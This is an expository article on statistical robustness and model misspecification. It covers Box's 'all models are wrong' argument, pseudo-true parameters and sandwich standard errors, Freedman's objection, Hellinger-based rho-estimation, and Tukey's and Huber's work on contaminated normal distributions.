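# Statistical robustness and model misspecification: choosing a useful model when none is true

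## Statistical models and why they are never exactly true

Statistical robustness is the study of how well statistical methods work when their assumptions are false. Those assumptions make up a statistical model, a simplified mathematical description of how some data arise, and *misspecification* is the mismatch between that description and whatever produced the data. Astronomers and surveyors faced the problem early, when they had to decide what to do with repeated measurements that disagreed. It occurs today wherever somebody fits a formula to data and then relies on it, as in a drug trial or a machine-learning system trained on one kind of photograph and used on another. Every model leaves something out, so every model is misspecified to some degree. Statisticians often advise each other to stop looking for the true model and pick a useful one. Whether that is good advice depends on what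 "useful" means and how much harm the model's false assumptions do.

### Five readings of one distance

Suppose a surveyor measures the same distance five times and gets 100.02, 99.98, 100.01, 99.97 and 100.02 metres. These five numbers are a *sample* from a *population*, the distribution of readings that this surveyor would get in the long run with this tape in this weather. Nobody knows that distribution exactly. A *model* is a family of candidate distributions, and a *parameter* is a number that helps to pick out one member of the family. The usual model here has two parameters, the true length μ and the standard deviation σ of the errors. Under this model, each reading equals μ plus an independent error from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero.

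An *estimator* is a rule for turning the sample into a guess at a parameter. Much of this vocabulary goes back to the English statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, complained that writers used one word, such as "mean", both for the true value and for the number they had computed from the data, and he gave the two things separate names. He also promoted a general recipe for building estimators, *maximum likelihood*: choose the parameter values under which the observed sample would have been most probable. For normal errors the logarithm of that probability density is

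−(n/2) log(2πσ²) − Σ(xᵢ − μ)² / (2σ²),

where n is the number of readings. The length μ enters only through the sum of squares, so the best μ is the one with the smallest sum of squared deviations, which is the ordinary average, here 100.00 metres. The recipe estimates σ² by the average squared deviation, and that puts σ at about 2.1 centimetres.

Statisticians judge an estimator by how it would perform over many fresh samples. *Bias* is the gap between the estimator's average over those samples and the true value. *Variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The squared bias plus the variance gives the mean squared error, a common overall score. Under the normal model, the average of n readings has no bias and a variance of σ²/n, so four times as many readings halve the typical error. The maximum-likelihood estimate of σ² is biased, however, and with five readings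 it is a fifth too low on average.

An estimator's *efficiency* is the smallest attainable large-sample variance divided by the estimator's own variance. With normal errors, the average has an efficiency of 100 percent and the median, the middle reading, has about 64 percent. A surveyor using the median would therefore need about 157 readings to match the precision of an average of 100.

All these scores assume that the errors are normal. Fisher himself gave a counterexample. Take a point one metre from a long straight wall and draw lines through it at random angles. The places where the lines hit the wall form a symmetrical hump (now called the Cauchy distribution) centred on the spot directly opposite the point. Averaging 100 hits doesn't improve the estimate of that spot. The average has exactly the same distribution as a single hit, because now and then a line runs almost parallel to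 the wall and hits it very far away. The median of the same 100 hits has a standard error of about 16 centimetres. Fisher added that in Karl Pearson's large system of curves, then in use, the mean is the best estimate of location only for the normal curve.

According to Hampel (2001) in *Robust statistics*, the normal error distribution was originally chosen to justify the arithmetic mean. Carl Friedrich Gauss wanted the best estimate of a quantity from repeated measurements, but the answer depended on an error distribution he did not know. He then asked which distribution would make the arithmetic mean, which people already trusted, the best estimate, and found that it was the normal distribution. Less than a century later, almost everybody believed that errors followed it. Hampel remarks that mathematicians thought this was an empirical fact, while users of statistics thought it was a mathematical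 theorem.

A model is misspecified when no member of it equals the population. That is, if g is the population's density and f_θ is the density that the model gives for parameter value θ, then g differs from f_θ for every θ. Misspecification is different from sampling error, which shrinks with more data. With a million readings, we could estimate the best-fitting bell curve almost perfectly, but the population still would not be a bell curve.

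### Where the mismatch comes from

Hampel (1973) argued in *Robust Estimation* that parametric models are never exactly true, except perhaps in some simple discrete cases. He gave three main reasons: data contain rounding and similar local inaccuracies, they contain gross errors, and people often intend the model only as an approximation.

Rounding is usually the least harmful. The surveyor's tape reads to the nearest centimetre, which is why 100.02 appears twice in the list. Two identical readings have probability zero under the normal model, so strictly speaking the five observations already refute it, but this hardly matters. Fisher calculated that even when normal data are rounded to steps as wide as one standard deviation, it takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ readings before the rounding error in the mean reaches a tenth of the mean's standard error. (He wrote "13,790 billion", using the old British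 billion of a million million.) One can always call a model false on grounds like these, but they give little reason to change the analysis.

Data can also contain gross errors, which are blunders such as a misplaced decimal point, a copying mistake, or a measurement of the wrong object. Suppose the surveyor writes the last reading as 110.02. This one wrong digit moves the average from 100.00 to 102.00 metres and the estimate of σ from 2 centimetres to 4 metres, while the median stays at 100.01 metres.

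Hampel collected what figures he could find on how often data contain wrong values. Paul Olmstead put "wild shots" at about 10 percent of engineering data. Cuthbert Daniel thought anything from under 1 percent to 20 percent was usual for industrial data, and mentioned as a rarity a set of about 3,000 values in which he could find nothing wrong. A spot check of medical records in a clinic turned up 8 to 12 percent. One investigator identified 5 percent of routine readings of earthquake recordings as certainly wrong and suspected another 2 percent. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10 percent of wrong values is the rule rather than the exception. In 2001 he gave a wider range, 1 to 10 percent for routine scientific data, with medical data easily above 20 percent.

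This evidence is thin by modern standards, since part of it reached Hampel second-hand or as remarks at a meeting. More recent counts of typing mistakes are lower. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* describes a manual review of lung-function records that produced 6 errors in 1,100 entered values, or 0.5 percent, compared with a reported 10 percent for data first copied onto a paper form. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that between 0.02 and 2.12 percent of entered values at four research sites were wrong before correction. But at the worst of those sites 44 percent of the subjects had at least one wrong value, and this figure matters more for an analysis that uses many variables per person. These counts also leave out errors from faulty instruments and mislabelled samples. It seems fair to conclude that the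 error rate varies enormously with the care people take, and that an analyst who assumes a rate of zero will usually be wrong.

The third reason applies even to data without blunders. The central limit theorem, the standard justification for the normal distribution, states that a sum of many small independent influences becomes normal in the limit, but real errors do not reach that limit. Hampel reports that even large, high-quality samples from astronomy and geodesy (the measurement of the Earth), with several thousand observations each, are "mildly but definitely" longer-tailed than the normal distribution, meaning that large errors are more common than it predicts. Friedrich Bessel's astronomical data showed this as early as 1818. Harold Jeffreys later analysed nine long series and concluded that careful measurements made under uniform conditions often follow t-distributions with about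 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. These look much like the normal distribution in the middle but have heavier tails. The difference is easy to underestimate by eye. An error of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 15,000 observations under the normal distribution, but about once in 280 under a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

If Jeffreys was right, the average is 80 to 93 percent efficient on good data, and the standard deviation, as a measure of spread, is only 40 to 83 percent efficient. An analyst unaware of this would assume that both are 100 percent efficient. Losing a tenth of the data's information matters little, but losing half of it without noticing is more serious. John Tukey showed in 1960 that even smaller departures from the assumed model can reverse the ranking of two estimators.

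Published results seem to depart from the normal law even more than single readings do. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories, and divided the disagreements between measurements of the same quantity by their stated uncertainties. Disagreements of five standard deviations occurred up to 100,000 times more often than the normal law predicts, and the distributions were often almost Cauchy, the shape for which Fisher found averaging useless. Some of this must come from scientists understating their uncertainties, so Bailey's result shows what to expect when combining published numbers, but not the shape of raw measurement error.

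### Box's argument

The best-known response to all this is the British statistician George Box's slogan "all models are wrong but some are useful". It heads a passage in Box (1979), *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, where he argues that it would be very remarkable if a simple model represented any real system exactly, but that cleverly chosen simple models can approximate one very well. His example is the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys it exactly, because real molecules take up room and attract one another. Yet it often predicts well, and it is also informative because its form comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave.

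Box argues that trying to repair a model wherever it might be wrong is an endless task. He imagines a modeler who starts by assuming normal errors. The errors might have heavy tails, so the modeler adds a parameter for that, then another because the errors might be skewed. Successive errors might also be related, so the modeler adds a term linking each error to the one before, but each error might also depend on the one before that. The form of the main equation and the choice of input variables are open to doubt too. Every added parameter has to be estimated from the same data, which usually reduces precision.

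Box therefore sees no need to ask whether such a model is true, since the answer is no if truth means the whole truth. For him, the only question of interest is "Is the model illuminating and useful?"

Nobody can add every detail to a model, but that doesn't settle whether a particular detail is worth adding, so the argument is not a general defence of crude models. Box thought some details were plainly worth adding. He cited a published analysis of data collected over time in which the investigators ignored the correlation between successive errors, and their measures of statistical significance came out about ten times too large. He recommended building in protection against the likely and dangerous failures beforehand, then checking the fitted model against the data to look for others.

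### What the advice commits one to

The advice is to choose a model that serves the purpose at hand and not to reject it merely because it is false. Two words in the short version, "choose one useful model", need care.

Whether a model is useful depends on its purpose. In *Robustness in statistical modelling*, Schofield imagines a survey of 1,000 household incomes in Seattle that happens to include Bill Gates. If he earns $10 billion a year, the sample average is at least $10 million whatever the others earn, so the median describes a typical household far better. But someone forecasting income-tax revenue needs the average, including the very rich, not the median. Hampel himself lists incomes among the exceptional cases where robust methods do not apply, if the target is the expected value. Schofield's own research includes subtler cases, in which the same false model was good for one question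 and poor for another. When he and his colleagues estimated animal populations from repeated counts, changing the model's assumptions greatly changed the estimated number of animals at a site, but the ratio between two sites held up comparatively well.

Many alternative models may do an equally effective job without any of them being right or wrong, as Hand (2015) puts it in *From evidence to understanding*. But Schofield found that several models of the relation between tree-ring growth and temperature fitted the data equally well and gave different historical temperatures. Their estimates were fairly consistent about when the climate was warming or cooling, but differed about how much. Someone who had used only one of the models would not have known about these differences. Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, made the general point that statisticians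 using standard methods take the form of the model as given, and that doubt about the form is likely to be more serious than the kinds of uncertainty they usually study.

Some people criticise the slogan even though they agree with it. David Cox, another British statistician, wrote in a comment on Chatfield's paper that it "does not seem helpful just to say that all models are wrong". He argued that the word "model" already implies simplification and idealisation, and that constructing idealised representations that capture "important stable aspects" of a system is a vital part of science. On this view, idealisation is not a reason to call a model wrong. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who quotes Cox in Error Statistics' *Excerpt from Excursion 4 Tour IV* (2019), goes further and says that no useful model is true, since a model that included every detail would not help anyone find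 anything out. For her, a model is adequate for a problem if people can use it to reach true or approximately true answers.

Cox's complaint about the slogan seems right, but it does little to weaken Box's argument, in which he also asks what a model is good for. The slogan does harm when someone uses it as an excuse. If all models are wrong, then "your model is wrong" no longer sounds like a criticism, and the surveyor's rounding and the surveyor's 110.02 end up in the same category, although they plainly belong in different ones.

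Telling them apart requires knowing how much harm each false assumption does. Box suggested treating this harm as the size of the departure from the assumption multiplied by the procedure's sensitivity to that kind of departure, so a tiny departure can do far more harm than a large one. Bartlett's test, a standard way to compare variances, gives badly misleading results when the tails depart from normality by too little for the usual checks to detect, while the corresponding tests for comparing means are barely affected. The advice also leaves out how to choose a model when every candidate is false and several may fit the data equally well.

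## What a fitted model estimates when it is wrong

A false model has no true parameter value, but fitting it still produces estimates, and with enough data these usually settle near a fixed value. That value is the parameter of the distribution in the model that is closest to the population distribution. The fitting method determines what "closest" means.

### The closest member of the model

For maximum likelihood, the measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. With g again for the population's density and f_θ for the model's, the divergence is

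D(g, f_θ) = ∫ g(x) log[g(x) / f_θ(x)] dx,

the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, averaged over the population. (For discrete data a sum replaces the integral.) If the population is a fair coin, a model with a 60 percent chance of heads has a divergence of 0.02, and a model with a 90 percent chance has 0.51. A model in which tails were impossible would have an infinite divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It isn't a distance in the everyday sense, since exchanging g and f_θ generally changes its value.

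The argument connecting this quantity to maximum likelihood is short. Given n independent observations, maximum likelihood picks the θ with the largest average log density, (1/n) Σ log f_θ(xᵢ). By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its population value as n grows, and that value splits into two terms:

E log f_θ(X) = E log g(X) − D(g, f_θ).

The first term on the right doesn't involve θ, so the θ that maximizes the left side also minimizes the divergence. This θ is the *pseudo-true parameter*, written θ*. If the model contains the population, the smallest divergence is zero and θ* is the true parameter.

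The average log density can approach its limit at every θ while its highest point stays away from the limit's highest point, so a proof that the estimate converges needs conditions that control the whole curve at once. It also needs the limit to have only one highest point. If we fit the location of a Cauchy curve of scale 1 to a population with half its values at −2 and half at 2, the locations −1.73 and 1.73 are equally good, and the estimate will land near one or the other depending on the sample. The Swiss statistician Peter Huber worked out suitable conditions in 1967. The econometrician Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed how to draw inferences when the model is wrong. He stressed that the estimate has a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity of interest.

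The surveyor's normal model illustrates both outcomes. Its expected log density is

−½ log(2πσ²) − E(X − μ)² / (2σ²),

which is largest when μ is the population's mean and σ² its variance, whatever the population's shape (provided that it has a variance). So a surveyor with heavy-tailed errors still gets the mean and the spread right in the long run. But the fitted curve remains wrong about large errors. If the errors follow a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the best-fitting bell curve makes errors beyond four standard deviations more than 50 times too rare, and more data won't change that.

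Suppose the surveyor had assumed Laplace errors instead, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak. Maximum likelihood would then have minimised the sum of absolute deviations, and the estimate would have approached the population's median. When errors are symmetrical, the median equals the mean, so the choice of model makes no difference in the long run. But the mean and median of the Seattle incomes are very far apart, so an analyst who picks one of these two models for incomes has also chosen which of the two to estimate, perhaps without noticing.

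Engineers train most machine-learning systems in a similar way. They choose the θ with the smallest average loss on the training data, where the loss is a penalty for the gap between a prediction f_θ(x) and the actual output y. With squared error as the penalty, the population value of the average loss also splits:

E(Y − f_θ(X))² = E(Y − m(X))² + E(m(X) − f_θ(X))²,

where m(x) is the average output at input x. The first term is noise that no prediction function can remove. Training therefore approaches the member of the model that is closest to m in squared distance, averaged over the inputs.

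### One curve and three straight lines

Because that average is taken over the inputs, the best fit of a wrong model can depend on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose y equals x² exactly and we fit a straight line by least squares. The best slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, and the best line passes through the point where x and y equal their means. If x is uniform on (0, 1), the covariance is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 and the variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

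| Inputs uniform on | Slope of the best line | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1/6 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | −13/6 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2/3 |

The relation between x and y is the same in every row. Only the inputs differ, but even with infinite data the three fitted slopes would differ, and the line from the first row would predict badly in the second. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the central fact about misspecified regression. When the true relation is a straight line, it doesn't matter where the inputs fall, because the slope is the same everywhere. Textbooks use this to justify treating the inputs as fixed numbers rather than random draws. That justification fails when the line is only an approximation, because the fitted line then depends on where the inputs fall.

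*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this could mislead an analyst. In a hypothetical study of women and men in one industry, income depends on education along the same curve for both sexes. If one group has more education than the other, the straight lines fitted to the two groups will have different slopes, and the analyst may well report that education pays better for one sex. In the parabola example, groups on (0, 1) and (1, 2) would appear to have returns of 1 and 3. Similarly, when researchers combine trials of one education subsidy from two places with different average schooling, the subsidy can seem to work better in one place even if the relation between schooling and income is identical in both.

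### Standard errors for a false model

An estimate of θ* also needs a standard error, and the textbook formula for it relies on the model being true. A more general formula takes only a few steps. Let s(x) be the derivative of log f_θ(x) with respect to θ, evaluated at θ*. Statisticians call it the *score*. At the estimate θ̂ the scores of all the observations sum to zero, since the likelihood is flat at its peak. Near θ* the average score is almost a straight line in θ, which gives

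θ̂ − θ* ≈ (1/J) × (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ),

where J measures how sharply the expected log density curves at its peak (it is minus the expected second derivative). The score has mean zero in the population, because θ* is the peak there. If K is the variance of the score, the average of n scores has variance K/n, and so

Var(θ̂) ≈ K / (nJ²).

With several parameters, J and K become matrices and the formula becomes J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n. It is called the *sandwich variance* because K sits between two copies of J⁻¹. When the model is true, K equals J, because the score has mean zero under f_θ at every θ, and differentiating that identity gives K − J = 0. The formula then reduces to the textbook variance, J⁻¹/n.

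Suppose an analyst estimates a mean with a normal model that fixes the variance at 1, when it is really 4. The score is x − μ, so J is 1 and K is 4. The textbook standard error is 1/√n, but the true one is 2/√n. A nominal 95 percent interval extends 1.96/√n to each side, which is only 0.98 true standard errors. If the estimate is normally distributed, the interval therefore covers the true mean about 67 percent of the time. Collecting more data doesn't improve the coverage, because the interval and the true standard error shrink at the same rate. A Bayesian posterior based on the same model is too narrow for the same reason.

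For the slope of a straight line, the sandwich estimate of the variance is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² rᵢ² / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]²,

where rᵢ is the vertical gap between a point and the fitted line. Each squared gap is a poor estimate of the variance at its own point, but White showed that the weighted sum is accurate in large samples. Econometricians usually recommend the formula for data whose noise is greater at some inputs than at others. Buja and colleagues emphasise a less familiar result of White's from 1980, that it also remains correct when the relation is curved.

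When a line is fitted to points on the parabola, its slope varies from sample to sample even without noise, because each sample has different inputs. With 100 inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1, the slope has a standard error of about 0.032, but the textbook formula gives about 0.026. That value is too small because the formula ignores that the gaps between curve and line are largest at the two ends, where points have the most influence on the slope. In large samples, the formula's 95 percent intervals cover the population slope about 88 percent of the time.

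Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2019) report in *Models as Approximations*, a rejoinder to comments on their work, that the statisticians Davison, Koch and Koh prefer to estimate the best line for the observed inputs rather than the population slope. In the parabola example, that line would have no sampling error, because the same inputs always give the same outputs. Buja and colleagues reply that in an observational study, a new sample would have new inputs too. This seems right if the study is meant to describe a larger population, but it is less convincing if the data already cover every case of interest.

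The effect of the correction varies in practice. Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six features of the tracts. For the industrial percentage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.32 to 0.59 and lowered the ratio of the estimate to its standard error from 2.8 to 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2. For the percentage of vacant properties, the ratio fell from 5.1 to 3.4, still well above the threshold. For median income, the standard error shrank by 42 percent. As a check, the team also used a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole rows of the data and refits the line each time. Its standard errors were within 6 percent of the sandwich standard errors.

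The textbook formula can also be nearly right when the model is wrong. Davison, Koch and Koh simulated misspecified regressions in which a test proposed by Buja and colleagues for comparing the two kinds of standard error rarely detected a difference. Buja and colleagues then calculated that the textbook standard errors in those simulations were off by only 2 and 4.5 percent, so there was very little difference to detect.

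The sandwich is accurate only in large samples, and the economists Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely applying a further correction to the degrees of freedom. It is also sensitive to outliers, because the formula squares each reading's gap. Some statisticians would rather avoid it. In *A debate about robust standard errors*, Andrew Gelman (2017) says that he would model unequal variances directly, to the extent that they matter for his question. This is clearly better in the example with the fixed variance, where estimating σ² from the data takes almost no extra work. It is harder when nobody knows how the variances differ.

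### Freedman's objection

A correct standard error is not much help if the model estimates the wrong quantity. In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, David Freedman (2009) argues that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich is unlikely to help much. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameters are "likely to be meaningless–except perhaps as descriptive statistics". The sandwich does not reduce bias, the gap between θ* and the quantity the analyst wanted to know.

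The dilemma leaves out some cases. A normal model with the variance fixed at 1 is seriously wrong when the variance is 4, but its μ is still the population mean, which is sensible to estimate, and the sandwich corrects the standard error. Freedman was mainly concerned with outcomes that are either 0 or 1, though, and his argument is much harder to answer there. An outcome that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so a model that gets the probabilities right also gets the variances right. If the observations are independent and the sandwich clearly differs from the textbook formula, the probabilities must be wrong.

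Advocates of assumption-lean regression accept the phrase "descriptive statistics". For Berk and colleagues, a population slope is a feature of the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, just as a mean is a feature of any distribution that has one, normal or not. Buja and colleagues interpret the least-squares slope as a weighted average of the slopes of the lines through every pair of data points, with each pair weighted by the squared distance between its inputs. For the parabola, the line through the points at x₁ and x₂ has slope x₁ + x₂, so the weighted average is 1 for inputs on (0, 1) and 3 for inputs on (1, 2). This average can be interpreted without assuming that the relation is straight. With several inputs, the same interpretation holds after each input is linearly adjusted for the others.

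Davison, Koch and Koh argued in their comment that analysts should not settle for the best line when a curve would fit better, but should improve the fit until any remaining discrepancy is barely detectable. Buja and colleagues called this "a recipe for reproducibility disasters" because a bad fit can be repaired in many ways, and different analysts would choose different ones. The same analyst might have chosen differently with another sample from the same population, and the final standard errors don't account for these choices. Someone who committed to an analysis before seeing the data may also be unable to change a model that turns out to be wrong.

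This is a good argument against unlimited tinkering, but it doesn't show that the best line answers the question people were asking. In another comment, Whitney, Shojaie and Carone gave a hard case in which an analyst adjusts linearly for a background variable whose real effect is curved. For a version with easy arithmetic, let W be symmetric around zero, and let the exposure X equal W² plus independent noise with a quarter of the variance of W². The outcome is Y = W² − 0.5X, so each unit of exposure lowers it by 0.5. Because W is uncorrelated with both X and Y, including it in a regression of Y on X doesn't change the slope on X, which approaches 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. The sandwich estimator would give a sound standard error for this slope, even though the slope has the wrong sign as an estimate of the effect.

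Buja and colleagues concede that a model can be so badly misspecified that it gets the direction of a causal effect wrong. As a check, they suggest refitting the model several times with weights that depend only on the inputs. Such weights change the distribution of the inputs but not the relation of output to input, so a quantity that describes the relation itself should not change. If a line is fitted to the parabola y = x² on (0, 2), its slope is 1 with all the weight on the lower half of the interval and 3 with all the weight on the upper half. They admit that curved effects become harder to find as the number of background variables grows.

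Freedman's objection therefore still seems to hold for causal questions, while the reply works for descriptive ones if people say which population they are describing. But Cosma Shalizi (2026), in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, lists how to interpret parameters in misspecified models among the things he still wants to understand better.

### A different distance gives a different answer

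The pseudo-true parameter can change with the measure of closeness, even when the model and the population are fixed. Suppose a model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Squared error and the log loss used in maximum likelihood both lead to the true probabilities if the model contains them, but they generally lead to different approximations if it doesn't. Squared error penalizes a small mistake in a predicted probability equally anywhere on the scale, while log loss penalizes a small mistake near 1 percent about 25 times as much as an equal mistake near 50 percent. Using log loss therefore improves the fit for rare events and worsens it for common ones.

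In other models the choice matters far more. Suppose the model is a uniform distribution on (0, θ), with θ unknown, while 99 percent of the population is uniform on (0, 1) and the other 1 percent sits at 10. The likelihood is zero for any θ below the largest observation and falls as θ rises above it, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the largest observation. A single 10 in the sample therefore moves the estimate from about 1 to 10. Baraud and Birgé (2017), in *Une alternative robuste au maximum de vraisemblance*, point out that one copying error in a million observations is enough to do this. They also describe a model of uniform distributions with a fixed width of 1, in which a few values far from the rest give every θ a likelihood of zero, so maximum likelihood produces no estimate.

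The cause is the logarithm, which goes to minus infinity as a density goes to zero. The *Hellinger distance*, h, has no such problem. Its square is

h²(g, f) = 1 − ∫ √(g(x) f(x)) dx,

which always lies between 0 and 1. For the contaminated population, h² is about 0.005 at θ = 1 and about 0.69 at θ = 10. (For this calculation, spread the 1 percent over a very thin band ending at 10, so that it has a density.) The closest uniform distribution in Hellinger distance is the one on (0, 1), which fits 99 percent of the data perfectly.

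The better answer depends on how the values at 10 arose. If they come from misplaced decimal points, 1 is right. If θ represents the highest water level a dam must hold back and the values at 10 are real floods, an engineer should prefer the maximum likelihood answer.

The population's density is unknown, so nobody can calculate its Hellinger distance to the model directly. *ρ-estimation*, which Baraud, Birgé and Mathieu Sart developed, instead compares the candidates in pairs. Maximum likelihood can also be described as comparing pairs of candidate densities t and u, using the sum of log[t(xᵢ)/u(xᵢ)] over the data. A positive sum favours t, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the candidate favoured over every other. A single observation that is impossible under t makes the sum minus infinity, which rules out t however well it fits the rest of the data. ρ-estimation limits each observation's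 contribution by replacing the logarithm with a bounded, increasing function ψ of r = √(t/u) that is zero at r = 1. One such function is ψ(r) = (r − 1)/(r + 1), which stays between −1 and 1.

Suppose that 99 of 100 observations lie between 0 and 1 and the other is at 10, and that we are comparing θ = 1 with θ = 10. Each of the 99 has a density of 1 under θ = 1 and 0.1 under θ = 10, so r = √10 and each adds about 0.52 in favour of θ = 1. The observation at 10 subtracts 1, so the total is about 50 in favour of θ = 1. With logarithms, it would have been minus infinity. The ρ-estimator is the candidate for which the largest total in favour of any rival is smallest. According to *Rates of convergence of rho-estimators for sets of densities satisfying shape constraints* (2015), in an example of this kind the estimator behaves as if the data contained only the observations between 0 and 1.

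This protection makes the computation harder. With logarithms, the total for a pair is one candidate's score minus the other's, so one can score every candidate once and take the highest. Baraud and Birgé note that only multiples of the logarithm have this property. With a bounded ψ, one has to find the strongest rival of each candidate and then compare the results.

The loss of precision when the model is right can be small. In *Robust estimation on a parametric model via testing*, Sart (2013) proved that a closely related estimator is very close to maximum likelihood in large samples, and just as efficient, if the model is true and sufficiently regular. In his simulations the two estimates were almost equal with high probability even in small samples. *Rho-estimators revisited* (2016) proves that when the set of candidate densities is convex, meaning that every mixture of two candidates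 is also a candidate, the maximum-likelihood estimate, if it exists, is itself a ρ-estimate. This result does not cover the uniform distributions on (0, θ), because a mixture of two of them has a step in the middle and so is not uniform.

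## Small departures from the model and Huber's robust estimator

The uniform model on (0, θ) is unusually fragile because one misplaced decimal point can determine the estimate. Estimators that are best for exactly normal data can also lose much of their precision when the population departs from the bell curve by less than an analyst would notice, even though the normal model looks safer because it treats large errors as rare rather than impossible. Statisticians learned this from an old dispute about how to measure spread.

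### Eddington, Fisher and Tukey

The *mean deviation* is the average distance of the readings from their mean. For the surveyor's original five readings it is about 2 centimetres, close to the standard deviation. In a normal population the mean deviation is about 80 percent of the standard deviation, so an analyst can estimate σ either from the standard deviation of the readings or by dividing their mean deviation by about 0.8.

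In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean deviation. In *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, Fisher (1920) objected that it wastes information. When errors are exactly normal, its efficiency is only 88 percent, so it needs about 114 readings to match the precision of a standard deviation calculated from 100. His objection seemed to settle the question for forty years.

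The American statistician John Tukey reopened it in 1960. As Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, recounts, he put a puzzle to his readers. Take a normal population and mix in a little of another one with the same mean and three times the standard deviation. Does the mean deviation gain or lose ground against the standard deviation? He told them to think long and carefully and then turn over two pages for the answer. His mixture, the *contaminated normal*, is

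(1 − ε) N(0, 1) + ε N(0, 9),

where ε is the share of readings from the wider population and 9 is that population's variance.

To compare the two measures fairly, we divide each one's variance by the square of the quantity it estimates. In large samples, n times this ratio is

- standard deviation: [3(1 + 80ε) / (1 + 8ε)² − 1] / 4
- mean deviation: (π/2)(1 + 8ε) / (1 + 2ε)² − 1

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation.

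| Share of wide readings, ε | Relative efficiency of the mean deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.0018 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 2.03 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 |

Fisher's advantage disappears once about 2 readings in 1,000 come from the wider population. (Kafadar says Tukey printed this threshold as 1.8 percent and Stigler (2010) says 0.8 percent, but the formulas give 0.18 percent, the corrected value that Kafadar and Hampel credit to Huber.) According to Stigler, Tukey reported that of the people he had quizzed, only Fisher had foreseen that so little contamination could have so large an effect.

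The reason is that the standard deviation is computed from squares, so its variance depends on the fourth powers of the readings. On average, the fourth power of a reading from the wider population is 81 times that of an ordinary reading, so at ε = 0.0018 the wide readings contribute about 13 percent of the total of the fourth powers. Even when the data are exactly normal, the 4.6 percent of readings beyond two standard deviations contribute 55 percent of that total.

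The precision of the standard deviation thus depends mostly on the tails, which are the hardest part of a distribution to model because few readings fall there. Out of 1,000 normal readings, about 680 lie within one standard deviation of the centre and only about 3 lie more than three standard deviations away. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, concludes that the normal model may be quite accurate in the centre, and that Fisher's mistake was to treat it as exactly true. In Tukey's mixture, Eddington's measure does better than the standard deviation at all the usual rates of gross errors, from 1 to 10 percent.

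But Hampel points out that the mean deviation isn't robust either and that better estimators exist. When the surveyor writes 110.02 for the last reading, the mean deviation jumps from 2 centimetres to 3.2 metres.

### Averages and medians

The same mixture also makes the average a less precise estimate of the centre, though the effect is less severe. The variance of the average of n readings is (1 + 8ε)/n, because a wide reading has variance 9 instead of 1. The median's large-sample variance is (π/2) / [n(1 − 2ε/3)²], which, for a given n, depends only on the height of the density at the centre. With no contamination, n times the variance is 1.00 for the average and 1.57 for the median. At ε = 0.1, it is 1.80 for both.

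Neither is a good choice at that point, where Hampel gives the average an efficiency of about 70 percent. He compares it with a 6 percent trimmed mean, which discards the lowest and highest 6 percent of the readings and averages the rest. The trimmed mean's efficiency stays above about 95 percent for every ε from 0 to 0.1. So an estimator between the average and the median can do nearly as well as the average on clean data and much better on slightly dirty data.

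The t-test, the standard test for comparing means, has a false-alarm rate that hardly changes when errors have heavy tails, and some statisticians were reassured by this. Tukey replied that efficiency matters at least as much. Hampel likewise points out that heavy tails make the test find fewer real differences and make its confidence intervals longer than necessary, even if the false-alarm rate stays roughly right.

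In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) notes that others had seen parts of this before Tukey. Simon Newcomb described measurement errors with mixtures of normal distributions in 1886, and Eddington knew that the mean deviation could do better in practice. In Huber's view, Tukey's decisive contribution was to see that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to departures that look negligible.

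### Huber's minimax problem

Tukey had tried one particular kind of contamination, but an analyst doesn't know what the bad readings look like. In 1964 Huber therefore considered every kind at once. The *contamination neighbourhood* of the standard normal distribution Φ is the set of all mixtures

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where H can be any distribution. Here ε is a fixed number, such as 0.05, chosen in advance.

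If ε is 0.1, this set contains the t-distributions with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom that Jeffreys found in careful measurements. The t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom is a standard normal with about 5 percent contamination, and the one with 5 degrees of freedom has about 9 percent. The set does not contain distributions of rounded data, such as lengths recorded in whole centimetres, because a mixture with a smooth normal part also produces values in between.

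Huber looked for the best estimator in a broad class. Choose a function ψ and let the estimate T be the solution of

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0.

Such an estimate is an *M-estimate*. With ψ(r) = r it is the average, and with ψ(r) equal to the sign of r it is the median. If F is symmetric around zero, n times the large-sample variance is

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ(X)²] / (E[ψ′(X)])²,

which is the sandwich formula with ψ in place of the score.

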